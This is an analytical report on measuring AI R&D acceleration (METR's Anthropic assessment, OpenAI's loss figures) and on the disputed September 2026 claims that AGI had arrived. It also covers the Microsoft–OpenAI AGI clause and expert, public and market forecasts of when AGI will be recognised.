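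### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR has also looked for acceleration inside a company, which outsiders would normally be the last to see. On 5 November 2026 it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

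The published estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This kind of index assigns an ability to each model and a difficulty to each test, choosing the values that best explain the results. This puts models on one scale even if they took different tests, but a point on that scale, unlike an hour, has no everyday meaning.

| Basis of the estimate | Growth since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
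|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier rate, making nearly two years' worth of progress in one. The figure is lower when it includes other companies' models. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its rivals do.

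The same data might contain a jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that Anthropic's public models alone fit a steady trend with a single step up when Claude Mythos, a new family of models, appeared. He thinks the unreleased models on METR's chart rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) replotted the points and found that a jump at Mythos also fits them quite well if the trend is 1.63 times as steep afterwards.

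The chart's newer trend is about 29 points a year, which puts the earlier one at about 15. A steady 15 points plus a single jump of 14 would produce the same gain over a year. That jump would equal eleven months of progress at the earlier rate, whereas AI Impacts counted only jumps worth at least ten years of progress. Whether progress sped up or jumped once, no single step on this index is much larger than the rest.

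METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training computing power is not the cause, and thinks other factors besides AI probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without people, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

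A doubled pace may conceal a much larger change in how researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's figure, although she had no part in the assessment:

1. AI capability depends on software and on the computing power used for training. If only the software improves faster, it has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
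2. Better software requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power doesn't change, the software speeds up only by the square root of the speed-up in the researchers' work. That work must therefore go four to nine times as fast.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the pace takes more, perhaps ten times.

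Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. Self-reports are weak evidence, and the second step of the calculation rests on a disputed assumption about computing power. Still, the calculation explains how researchers could feel that everything has changed while the slope of an index only doubles.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. The redactions cover the reasons for the 80% guess, so readers have to trust METR on it. Readers can see the index scores behind the figure of 1.9, but those scores measure well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely they track ability in the wider world. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague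 without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

The episode is a small test of whether defining a threshold in advance prevents late recognition that it has been crossed. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in a filing to investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra concluded within days that it already had. An estimate of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, can't show whether progress has reached twice the earlier rate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, judged it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed an early-warning threshold. That judgment came nearly four months after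 15 July, slightly longer than time horizons now take to double.

### OpenAI's loss figures

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures and argued that all developers should use this measure to compare models and agree on safety standards.

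OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own code, which it keeps out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that later models have gone below 0.8. If the loss uses natural logarithms, 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct next piece of code, 0.91 to 40% and 0.76 to 47%.

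*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two joined straight lines to the loss figures for 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as developers add computing power, would have suggested a slowdown, because each further reduction takes more computing power than the last.

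This is the sharpest acceleration in any of the series, and it doesn't depend on a choice of exam questions. But it comes from one company, and the steep line covers only nine months. A sevenfold change in the loss also doesn't mean that AI's abilities are growing seven times as fast, since nobody knows how much ability a given fall in loss produces. The measure also misses what developers add after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

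Loss may still be more informative than the amount of computing power a company uses. A METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers loss because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

### Sudden abilities on smooth curves

According to OpenAI, a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The loss had been falling for years, but the results came in quick succession. OpenAI thinks a "similar avalanche" of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, overfeed.news reports.

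An open problem in mathematics is a test with a severe pass mark, since a proof with one gap in it doesn't count. Suppose that a proof or a project has 100 steps, that one mistake ruins it, and that AI's error rate on each step halves every year:

| Year | Errors per step | Chance of completing all 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 4% | 2% |
| 3 | 2% | 13% |
| 4 | 1% | 37% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 61% |
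| 6 | 0.25% | 78% |

AI's error rate shows the same improvement every year, but somebody who tries one project a year will probably see failure through the fourth year and success from the fifth. If the pass mark is a 50% chance of success, AI fails in each of the first four years and passes in the fifth, even though the improvement that year was the same as in the others.

AI researchers have argued about this effect under the name "emergent abilities". In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks, such as arithmetic with several digits, at which small language models scored close to chance and larger ones suddenly did well. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps came from the scoring. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums instead of requiring every digit to be right, performance rose smoothly with size. This makes what happens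 inside the model much less mysterious. But for a user who needs the right total, the answers still go from almost always wrong to almost always right as models grow.

Requiring higher reliability can also delay a date by years. METR doesn't report time horizons at 99% success, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones, but it expects them to follow a similar trend. On the invented curve with a 50% horizon of 32 minutes, the 99% horizon is less than ten seconds. If both double every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon reaches 32 minutes more than two years after the 50% horizon does. Long after others have accepted that human-level AI has arrived, someone who requires near-perfect reliability could therefore still deny it.

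A combined index can hide an abrupt change, just as a pass mark can make gradual progress look abrupt. If an index is the average of 50 tests and AI goes from 0% to 100% on one of them overnight, the index rises by only two points, which might be no more than it rises in an ordinary month. People whose work depends on that ability could say which day it changed, but someone following only the index might not notice.

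## Who already says human-level AI has arrived

In the first week of September 2026, two of the most senior people in the AI industry said that AGI had arrived. Other experts disagreed, though they were judging the same model from mostly the same test results. Their dispute lets us see how people judge the arrival of human-level AI while it may be under way.

Industry leaders had made similar claims before. Around the end of 2025, Altman suggested on a podcast that AGI might already have "whooshed by", Windows Central reported. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, suggested that current models had reached a kind of AGI and said Claude could code about as well as the company's top engineers, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026). In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that AGI had arrived. He defined it as the ability to create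 a company worth $1 billion, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. That summer Altman instead said that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, according to 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*.

### Six days in September

Altman spoke first, in a podcast interview that Sources released on 1 September. He called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" that was "very poorly defined", according to the Australian magazine Information Age. He thought declaring AGI would not be significant, and said people at OpenAI talk much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence". But he also said AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close. At a preview of GPT-6 Astra for important customers, he predicted it would be the first model to invent new things in a way that matters, which he called "a very AGI-like thing", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's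 sobering siren* (2026).

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. At the press briefing, Greg Brockman said that in a couple of years people would look back and ask when AGI was created. "I think it's going to be about this time," he said, "and I think it might be about this model." The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he left readers to decide whether Astra qualified but added, "I think we're there". According to Siegler, when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's official account listed Astra's test results and did not use the term AGI.

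On 5 September Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe built the data centre in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained Astra, called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Huang replied the next day that "AGI has arrived" and that another 400,000 Nvidia chips would follow. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the same day. Pachocki called for extreme caution and argued that no company could safely keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Altman shared the essay and called it important.

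| Speaker | Judgement | Test he named | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | "Sort of" here, or close | None | Runs OpenAI, which is worth over $852 billion and is preparing to sell shares to the public |
| Brockman | "I think we're there" | None of his own | President of OpenAI |
| Lochmiller | Abilene is AGI's birthplace | None | Crusoe built the data centre and was raising about $3 billion |
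| Huang | "AGI has arrived" | None in September | Nvidia sold the chips and invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February |

These interests are a reason to discount the declarations, but they don't show that the declarations are false. They also don't fully explain who said what, because Altman had as much to gain as Brockman and still called the term irrelevant. Some critics had interests too. Gary Marcus had his bet to win and has built much of his reputation on doubting the industry.

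Huang's silence about his earlier test is more damaging. He did not say that Astra had created a billion-dollar company, or that he no longer thought this was the right test. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that such a company remained hypothetical until somebody built one with AI. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, AI's time horizon would have roughly tripled between March and September, so Huang used the same word for systems of quite different ability.

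### One model, two scores

Brockman pointed to Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the player must work out what the controls do and what the goal is, then reach it. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the test, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

In the spring, no leading company's model had scored even 1%, according to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* stated flatly, "We do not yet have AGI," and presented data from 458 human players as the proof. By September ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* was reporting these scores:

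| Amount of reasoning | Standard set-up | OpenAI's set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard set-up, the model keeps only its written notes from one move to the next. OpenAI's set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. Human players kept their memories, so in this respect OpenAI's set-up gives the fairer comparison. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to pass in the standard set-up. It now publishes both scores.

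Astra also learned efficiently. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions they needed on each level, counting only people who finished. In OpenAI's set-up, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI.

Even so, the organisation did not claim that Astra was AGI. It had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it was not changing its standard afterwards. The puzzles have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Failing them can show that an AI lacks an ability people have, but an AI that passes may still lack others. The weakness of such a test is that it can only delay a declaration of AGI. ARC Prize is considering tests of self-improvement and open-ended innovation next, which many ordinary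 people would fail.

### The experts who disagreed

On 10 September the AGI Society published a comparison of Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. The society pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition or a standard of evidence, and that there is no generally accepted test. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well AI uses ordinary computer programs. For some proposed tests, including Turing's, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tried Astra on others.

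The comparison also separates Astra from OpenAI's other systems. Within days of the declarations, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra helped formalise and verify it. Anyone who credits Astra with the discovery is judging OpenAI's models as a group. That may be a reasonable way to judge whether human-level AI exists, but it means that no single release marks its arrival, and outsiders can't test the whole group because part of it is private.

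Marcus answered Huang within hours. He wrote that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and had attempted "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", Forrester reported. Marcus had drawn up his ten requirements with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, and the two had agreed that meeting eight would be strong evidence of generality. The requirements include writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. Most people could do the last two, but hardly anyone could write the screenplay, so a system could fail this test on tasks that most people would also fail.

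Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, doubted Astra for the opposite reason. He told Information Age he was very confident that researchers could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", which depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to pay for. The company has elsewhere described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, and smarter at what.

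Marcus, Walsh and Johnson all rejected the declarations that human-level AI has arrived. Better AI could satisfy Marcus if it met his requirements, and Walsh if researchers searched for childish failures and found none. It could not satisfy Johnson, who thinks researchers lack a definition stable enough to support any verdict.

OpenAI did formally announce that Astra had crossed a different threshold, as the first model it rated "critical" for cybersecurity. The company gives that rating to models that can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that OpenAI delayed the release for extra safety tests and kept the most powerful cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers. This threshold had a written description and practical consequences, so OpenAI could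 recognise that Astra had crossed it before the public used the model, which its leaders could not do for AGI.

### The case that it had already happened

Seven months before Astra, four academics from philosophy, computer science and linguistics argued in *Nature* that human-level AI already existed. None of them was launching a product. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that "we are no longer alone in the space of general intelligence" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

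Their argument begins with what people lack. Nobody knows everything, performs every mental task or works without error, so general intelligence can't require these things. It can't require a body that moves freely either, since the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. And it can't require superintelligence. They then consider three levels of evidence, which Erika Johnson sets out in an article for the University of California:

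1. Basic literacy and adequate conversation, as in the Turing test.
2. Gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues judged that the best language models had reached the first two. They thought it unfair to demand the third of a machine, since hardly any human reaches it. In response to critics who point out that models invent facts, Chen and colleagues answered that people have false memories and biases and we still call them intelligent.

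This standard's main strength is its consistency. Anyone who denies that AI is generally intelligent because it can't write an Oscar-winning film has to explain why the same test doesn't exclude nearly everybody. But the argument is weaker on learning. A person who can't do a job can often learn it over several months and remember what they learned, which is a large part of what makes human intelligence general. Only a few months earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5 zero for long-term memory storage, and the fact that no individual can do everything doesn't answer that objection.

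*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The switch matters because many people expect "AGI" to be able to take over most jobs, and an AI could have broad abilities without being reliable enough for that. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), a letter in *Nature*, objects that behavioural tests may reward pattern matching instead of thought.

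A reply published by Tech Policy Press goes further and rejects functionalism, the view that a machine which consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. It argues that AI companies have made Turing's question a design goal, and build systems to produce the language that observers would treat as evidence of a mind. This is a good reason to distrust conversation as a test. It is less convincing when the AI produces a proof that a computer can check, because fluent language can't make a false proof pass. Someone who rejects functionalism entirely can still accept the proof and deny that the machine is intelligent, however many more proofs it finds.

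If Chen and colleagues are right, Brockman's date is too late, and human-level AI had arrived by February 2026, with models that had become ordinary products by September.

### A contract that required an answer

For several years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a financial stake in whether AGI had arrived. Willison (2026) collected their public statements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, so the arrangement depended on a distinction between technology developed before and after AGI.

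| Period | How the companies would establish AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI's board would declare it | Microsoft's access to later technology |
| From 2023, as The Information reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | The same |
| From October 2025 | OpenAI would declare it and independent experts would verify it | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its access to research methods and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft |
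| From April 2026 | No procedure | Nothing |

The original clause gave OpenAI's board an incentive to declare AGI, because OpenAI could then withhold its best technology from Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion. Microsoft pressed to have the clause removed and considered walking away, according to Fortune (2025). The money at stake may also have discouraged clear measurement of AI progress. Fortune cites a Wired report that OpenAI staff had debated whether to publish a paper on measuring that progress, because it might complicate a later declaration of AGI.

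The profit test could count narrow products that sell well as human-level AI, and it could also exclude an AI that had reached human level but earned too little because a rival offered something just as good for less. The figure came from the maximum profit OpenAI's early investors were entitled to, so it reflected what those investors wanted rather than a view of what counts as human-level intelligence.

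In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an "independent expert panel" would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved human-level AI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified a declaration or until 2030, whichever came first. The panel is the closest the industry has come to the committee that dates American recessions. It took the final decision away from OpenAI, which stood to gain most from a declaration, but the companies did not publish the standard the panel would apply. In February 2026 they confirmed in a joint statement that the contractual definition and the process had not changed.

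Microsoft and OpenAI abandoned the arrangement two months later. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that it would have a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP* gives the same terms. Microsoft's announcement does not contain the word "AGI". Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent advisory firm, concluded that reaching AGI would no longer end the payments.

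Both companies said they wanted greater predictability, which a fixed date provides. Under the terms of October 2025, a formal declaration of AGI would have started a review with billions of dollars at stake, and Microsoft would have had every reason to contest it. The change removed that process, so by September 2026 Brockman could say that OpenAI was "there" at no cost to either company and with no panel to check the claim.

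### What the public, researchers and investors believe

Pollsters have rarely asked directly whether AGI exists, but the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, did so in a survey of 3,500 American adults, run in waves between 2021 and 2023. BroBible reports that 30% believed AI capable of any task a human can perform already existed. This was years before Brockman's announcement, when very few experts would have agreed. Some people will therefore be able to say they recognised AGI by the time it arrived only because they already believed, wrongly, that it existed.

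A poll of 1,110 American adults that YouGov ran from 16 to 20 July 2026 avoided the term and asked how well AI thinks:

| AI compared with | AI is better | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|
| The average person, at thinking | 33% | 29% |
| People, at factual questions | 44% | 18% |
| People, at complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| People, at creative questions | 25% | 37% |

Another 25% said that AI and the average person think about equally well. So before Astra's release, 58% already put AI at or above the human average, which is close to "human-level" in the everyday sense. But the question has no definite meaning, and politics influenced the answers, with Democrats more likely than Republicans to say that AI thinks better than Donald Trump.

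Researchers seem much more doubtful, although the surveys of them are indirect. In one that The Decoder describes, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current methods would produce AGI, which suggests they didn't think those methods had already produced it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked its panel when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. Its strict definition required AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert thought such agreement was decades away.

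Investors did not behave as if the world had changed either. On the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell by 2%, and shares in CoreWeave, a data-centre company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose by 15%. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that share prices reflect too many things to be a useful measure. He prefers real (after-inflation) interest rates, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one point to real rates, so they would be close to 10% if investors expected growth of 10% a year. Real rates had risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra hardly changed them.

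Halperin also cited research by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields tend to fall when companies release major AI models. He thinks this suggests investors were disappointed, but said that those who fear AI's dangers might also lower yields by buying government bonds for safety. Either way, bond prices reflect what investors expect AI to do to the economy. An investor could believe that human-level AI exists and still expect companies to take twenty years to reorganise around it.

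### Predicting the verdict of hindsight

Huang's statement was about Astra. Brockman's was partly a forecast of what other people will say later, so it is unusually relevant to the claim that people will recognise AGI only in hindsight. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026), recorded before the launch, Brockman had already said that he personally thought "we're there".

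People who say human-level AI already exists disagree slightly about when it arrived. Altman's remark about AGI whooshing by points to 2025 or earlier, Chen and colleagues to February 2026 at the latest, and Brockman to September. These dates are close enough that historians of the Industrial Revolution would count them as agreement. The disagreement is larger with people who say it hasn't arrived, some of whom expect it decades from now.

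The September dispute can't show which group will prevail, because people would probably be arguing in much the same way in any of three cases: human-level AI arrived in 2026 and broad agreement will follow, it is still several years away and Huang and Brockman were early, or people will never agree on the concept. The dispute does rule out that human-level AI arrived with Astra and everybody could see it.

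Siegler doubts that people will look back on Astra as the moment everything changed, because he thinks there may be no single such moment. The critics' behaviour will be better evidence. Marcus and Brundage published their ten requirements in advance, so when AI meets eight of them, others can see whether Marcus accepts the result or asks for a harder test. If the critics concede as AI passes their tests, agreement is forming. But if that happens in 2029, with a model that can do things Astra could not, the critics would have good reason to date human-level AI to 2029. People would then look back and agree, as Brockman predicted, but on a later date than his.

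## What surveys and forecasting platforms say about the date

A forecast of when human-level AI will arrive depends partly on who or what decides that it has. Some forecasting questions resolve when a system passes stated tests, others when named people agree, or a company announces, that AGI exists. In early December 2026, the median forecast for *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a test-based question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, was April 2030. Experts surveyed that spring thought it would take until about 2050 for most of them to agree that AGI exists, if they ever did.

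### When most experts will agree

Brockman predicted that people would look back and date AGI to about September 2026. Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) make a similar but more precise prediction about when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute set up the panel to survey computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public each month about what they expect from AI. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters, who made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments about world politics.

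The institute asked about AGI in its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Each member gave the probability that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year they expect this to happen if it does. Under the panel's strict definition, the AI must be on sale and must beat 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. The AI is compared with professionals as they performed in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise if AI helps them get better at their jobs.

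The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

It is easy to read this as an even chance of AGI by 2050. But the date of 2050 assumes that the panel will agree at some point this century, which the experts thought only 80% likely. Multiplying by 80% removes the assumption:

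| By | Chance, if most of the panel ever agrees | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the middle column reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the experts' unconditional median is about 2057. For superforecasters, the overall chance by 2047 is 40%, so their unconditional median is also later than the published one.

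These figures are approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't always give the median of the products. Suppose three experts put the chance of the panel ever agreeing at 100%, 80% and 60%, and the chance of agreement by 2050, if it ever comes, at 50%, 90% and 10%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own overall chances of agreement by 2050 are 50%, 72% and 6%, with a median of 50%.

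The answers also include any delay in recognition, so we can't tell from them when the experts expect the capability itself. An expert who expects AI to meet the definition in 2042, and thinks colleagues will take eight years to accept it, should answer 2050. The remaining 20% covers both the chance that nobody builds such an AI this century and the chance that somebody does but most of the panel never agrees.

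The main text of the institute's account gives the criteria above, but a footnote defines AGI as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. AI could outperform 90% of accountants years before it outperformed the best one, so a forecaster using the footnote's definition would have reason to give a later date.

The same survey suggests that experts expect AI to have large effects before they expect agreement that AGI exists. Members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave levels 9 and 10 a combined chance of 35%, while the median estimate of the chance that most of the panel will agree by 2039 that AGI exists was roughly 20%. The comparison is loose because a few very high estimates raise an average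 more than a median. Among members who had also answered nine months earlier, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

Panel members expected narrower abilities much sooner. The median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 AI would complete software tasks that take people eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The superforecasters' date was 2028 and the public's was 2037. The experts' date is twenty years earlier than their date for agreement on AGI, perhaps because the definition of AGI covers every non-physical occupation and most work is messier than METR's software tasks. The survey closed almost four months before Brockman and Huang made their declarations, so it can't show whether GPT-6 Astra changed anyone's mind.

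### Whether Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists

In 2022 the same institute ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity, with 169 forecasters. The organisers asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom, the author of *Superintelligence*, would affirm by certain dates that AGI exists. They also asked when one AI system would pass four tests: a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to catch it out, questions from many fields of expertise, programming problems at the level of a job interview, and learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. Hadshar gives the median answers:

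| Forecasters | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | AI passes the four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 |
| Experts on AI | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 |

Superforecasters' probability that Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists passes 50% in about 2077, if it rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2100. That is 17 years after their median date for the tests. For all experts, the probability passes 50% in about 2056, ten years after their median date for the tests.

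The gap may mean that these forecasters expected recognition to come long after the ability. Or they may reasonably have thought that Bostrom would want more from AGI than those four tests measure. The groups were also small, with at most 32 superforecasters and 15 experts answering the question about Bostrom. Only five of the experts specialised in AI.

Bostrom might change his standard or have an unusual one, which is a weakness of a question that depends on his judgment alone. But such a question doesn't depend on the majority of a panel, whose membership may be very different by 2065.

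In autumn 2023, 45% of 231 experts and analysts thought it likely that there would be a scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved, while 49% thought it unlikely, according to Imagining the Digital Future's *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence*. These figures are shares of people, not probabilities. If everyone who answered "likely" meant a 60% chance and everyone who answered "unlikely" meant 10%, their average would be about 34%.

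### Betting on an announcement

Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events, has offered markets on whether a company will announce that it has achieved AGI. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* and Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, pages from a cryptocurrency wallet that lists such markets, give these prices as percentages:

| Announcement by the end of | Any company (June 2026) | OpenAI (April 2026) |
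|---|---|---|
| 2026 | – | 15% |
| 2027 | – | 26% |
| 2028 | 64% | – |
| 2029 | 71% | 44% |
| 2030 | 73% | – |

In June, traders gave a 64% chance of an announcement by the end of 2028 and only a 73% chance by the end of 2030. If the prices depended mainly on technical progress, the chance would probably keep rising more steadily. Traders may have thought that a company willing to make the announcement would do so soon, and that the others might never do it.

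Under the rules of the market on any company, the company must officially announce that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Calling a system "AGI-like" or "AGI-level" isn't enough, so Altman's description of invention as "a very AGI-like thing" doesn't count. Brockman's "I think we're there" also seems to fall short, because OpenAI made no formal announcement. Huang did say that AGI had arrived, but not that Nvidia had achieved it. A bettor who correctly predicted the September declarations would therefore have had no grounds to collect.

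An earlier Metaculus question on whether a major AI lab would claim in 2025 to have developed AGI also resolved "no", although Altman suggested around the end of that year that AGI might already have "whooshed by". Another Metaculus question, on whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days of GPT-5's release that the model was AGI, also resolved "no".

Government statements can also settle a forecasting question. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether, by 31 July 2026, any national government would publicly declare that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had been achieved. The declaration had to be a formal claim that used the term. A statement from an American official that OpenAI had achieved AGI would have counted, but the same statement from OpenAI would not.

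All these questions measure whether people in authority are willing to use a particular word. If other executives come to share Altman's view that AGI is an irrelevant marketing term, an official announcement could become less likely as AI improves.

### When AI will pass the tests

Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller contacted about 550 people for a survey in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, defined human-level AI as a machine that can do most jobs at least as well as a typical person. They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance of human-level AI, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The average date for a 50% chance was later, at 2081, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers raised the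 average.

The overall median of 2040 depends heavily on who replied. People from AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and their median was also 2040. The median was 2048 for people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 both for members of the Greek AI association and for the most-cited AI researchers. Two-thirds of the replies came from people at events that Müller or Bostrom had helped to run, and only a tenth of the Greek association's members answered.

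AI Impacts has surveyed many more researchers about a harder standard. It defines human-level AI as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median forecast among the 2,778 researchers it surveyed in 2023 was 2047, 13 years earlier than in its 2022 survey, according to Sarma and colleagues. In early 2026, they still described the 2023 survey, published in 2024, as the latest large survey of experts.

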